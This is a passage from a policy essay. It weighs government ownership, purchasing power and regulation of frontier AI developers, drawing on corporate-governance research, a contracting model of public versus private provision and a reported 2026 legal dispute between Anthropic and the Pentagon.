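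A lower share price isn't always a sign of bad oversight, but the interference that Bortolotti and colleagues describe wasn't meant to improve safety. In one of their examples, the Kuwait Investment Office was accused of taking $300 million from a Spanish conglomerate it controlled, mainly to pay for publicity supporting the first Gulf War.

*Government ownership and corporate governance* (Borisova, Brockman and colleagues, 2012) found that companies with more government ownership had worse governance, or internal oversight, on average. According to the CFA Institute's summary, *Government Ownership and Corporate Governance* (2013), the study covered 373 companies in 14 EU countries from 2003 to 2008, and governments owned part of 133 of them. Companies with more state ownership had fewer board committees and more powerful chief executives. Companies in which governments held golden shares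 had less independent and less transparent boards.

In common-law countries, by contrast, more government ownership went with better governance. That is encouraging for the United States, which is a common-law country, but only about 17% of the companies were in such countries. The scores also measure how a company arranges its board, not whether the board finds faults. Governments often keep stakes in former state monopolies, some of which may have had weak boards long before anyone rated them.

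### The case for public ownership

The strongest argument against private provision is that contractors lower quality to save money where a contract can't stop them. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, using prisons as the main example. A contract can fix the number of guards but can't fully describe good judgement in the use of force, so a contractor can hire cheaper, less capable guards and keep the savings.

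In a simplified version of their model, the person running the service can take on two projects, each requiring effort k. One saves c but does harm worth b that the contract doesn't forbid. The other improves quality by q. A contractor keeps the whole saving but has to negotiate payment for the improvement and gets half its value. A public employee needs the government's approval for either project and gets a smaller share of the net benefit, λ/2, where λ is between 0 and 1.

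- The contractor cuts costs if c > k, and improves quality if q/2 > k.
- The employee cuts costs if λ(c − b)/2 > k, and improves quality if λq/2 > k.

The harm, b, affects only the employee's decision. Suppose that, in millions of dollars, k is 6, c is 10, b is 30 and q is 20, and that λ is 0.5. The contractor takes on both projects. The cost cut leaves society $26 million worse off and the improvement leaves it $14 million better off, for a net loss of $12 million. The employee takes on neither, so society neither gains nor loses. But if the harm were only $12 million, the contractor's two projects would produce a net gain of $6 million, and the government should hire the contractor.

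Public provision is therefore better when hidden harm is large and new ideas matter little. Frontier AI meets only the first condition. A developer that skips a containment test saves time and leaves others to bear much of the risk, but better safeguards still have to be invented. The model also assumes that the government cares about the harm. An official who mainly wants a rising share price or a more capable weapon may approve the same cuts as a contractor.

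Konisky and Teodoro's results don't refute this argument, because Konisky and Teodoro counted breaches of written rules, whereas Hart and colleagues wrote about quality that nobody can write into a rule. For example, a public hospital could break more pollution rules than a private one and still treat its patients better.

The argument applies to overseers too, because no contract can specify how hard an auditor should look for an unknown flaw. Some of Gujarat's private auditors sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements. A salaried government tester gains little by skipping a difficult test, but also has less reason to invent a better one. A nonprofit such as METR has no owners who would profit from skipped tests, so it has some of the same protection against them without being publicly owned.

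### The Pentagon as Anthropic's customer

Governments also gain influence over developers by buying from them. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department were negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

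After the talks broke down in February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term the government had reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes the lawsuit that followed in California. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label in March. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, finding that the government had punished the company for criticism and given it no chance to respond.

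MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Lin accepted the department's right to choose another supplier but didn't believe it feared sabotage. Days before applying the label, Hegseth proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran in March.

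The Pentagon won a separate case in September, under a different rule. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the appeals court majority's reasoning that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that it would block tasks the contract allowed. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. They did not dispute Lin's conclusions in the California case. The 2–1 ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' defence work, but not from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

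Each side has a serious argument. Elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But a company should be able to refuse to sell a product for uses it considers dangerous, and say so publicly, without losing its other customers.

The dispute was partly about whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude after delivery. The Pentagon feared it could, but Lin found that the company had no back door into models running on national security systems. She thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding of its technology. A technical inspection that both sides trusted might have settled whether Anthropic had such access, but not the disagreement over weapons and surveillance.

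The main lesson for oversight is that a customer's interests can conflict with a regulator's. A safety regulator might welcome a developer's limits on its own model, but the Pentagon treated them as a defect. A large customer can also act faster than most regulators, and the Pentagon did so here without first hearing from the company.

### One government in three roles

By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was restricting AI developers' releases, buying or refusing to buy their products, and discussing a stake in at least one of them. Combining these roles could damage trust in its safety decisions, even correct ones, because people may suspect that it is lenient towards OpenAI to protect a future investment, or harsh towards Anthropic as revenge over a contract.

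There is no public evidence that the talks about shares changed any safety decision. The government was restricting GPT-5.6 when the talks became public. Even without a stake in AI, Trump opposed slowing it down, so the lack of one hadn't made him cautious.

Altman's plan for the government to hold equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce the risk of favouritism, but it would give the government a financial interest in the whole industry's growth. The government would also have a new reason to resent a developer that refused to contribute a stake.

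A golden share could give the government a veto over dangerous releases without giving it a share of the profits. Borisova and colleagues' results and the Pentagon dispute are reasons for caution, because a government could use the same veto to punish a critic. A law that set out the grounds for a veto and let the company appeal would limit that danger, but the result would look much like ordinary regulation.

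If the government does buy shares in AI companies, it should keep ownership separate from model testing. The Commerce Department holds the Intel stake and also contains CAISI, the main federal tester of AI models. If it also held shares in OpenAI, CAISI's staff would be testing the products of a company their own department partly owned. An independent fund with no say over regulation would be a better owner, and CAISI would need a budget and a right to publish that neither the fund's managers nor the Pentagon could take away.

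Even then, one president could appoint the heads of all these bodies. A private evaluator such as METR, or a foreign one such as Britain's AISI, would provide a check from outside that government. If CAISI cleared a model and AISI found a serious fault in it, Congress and the public would at least have a reason to ask why the two results differed.
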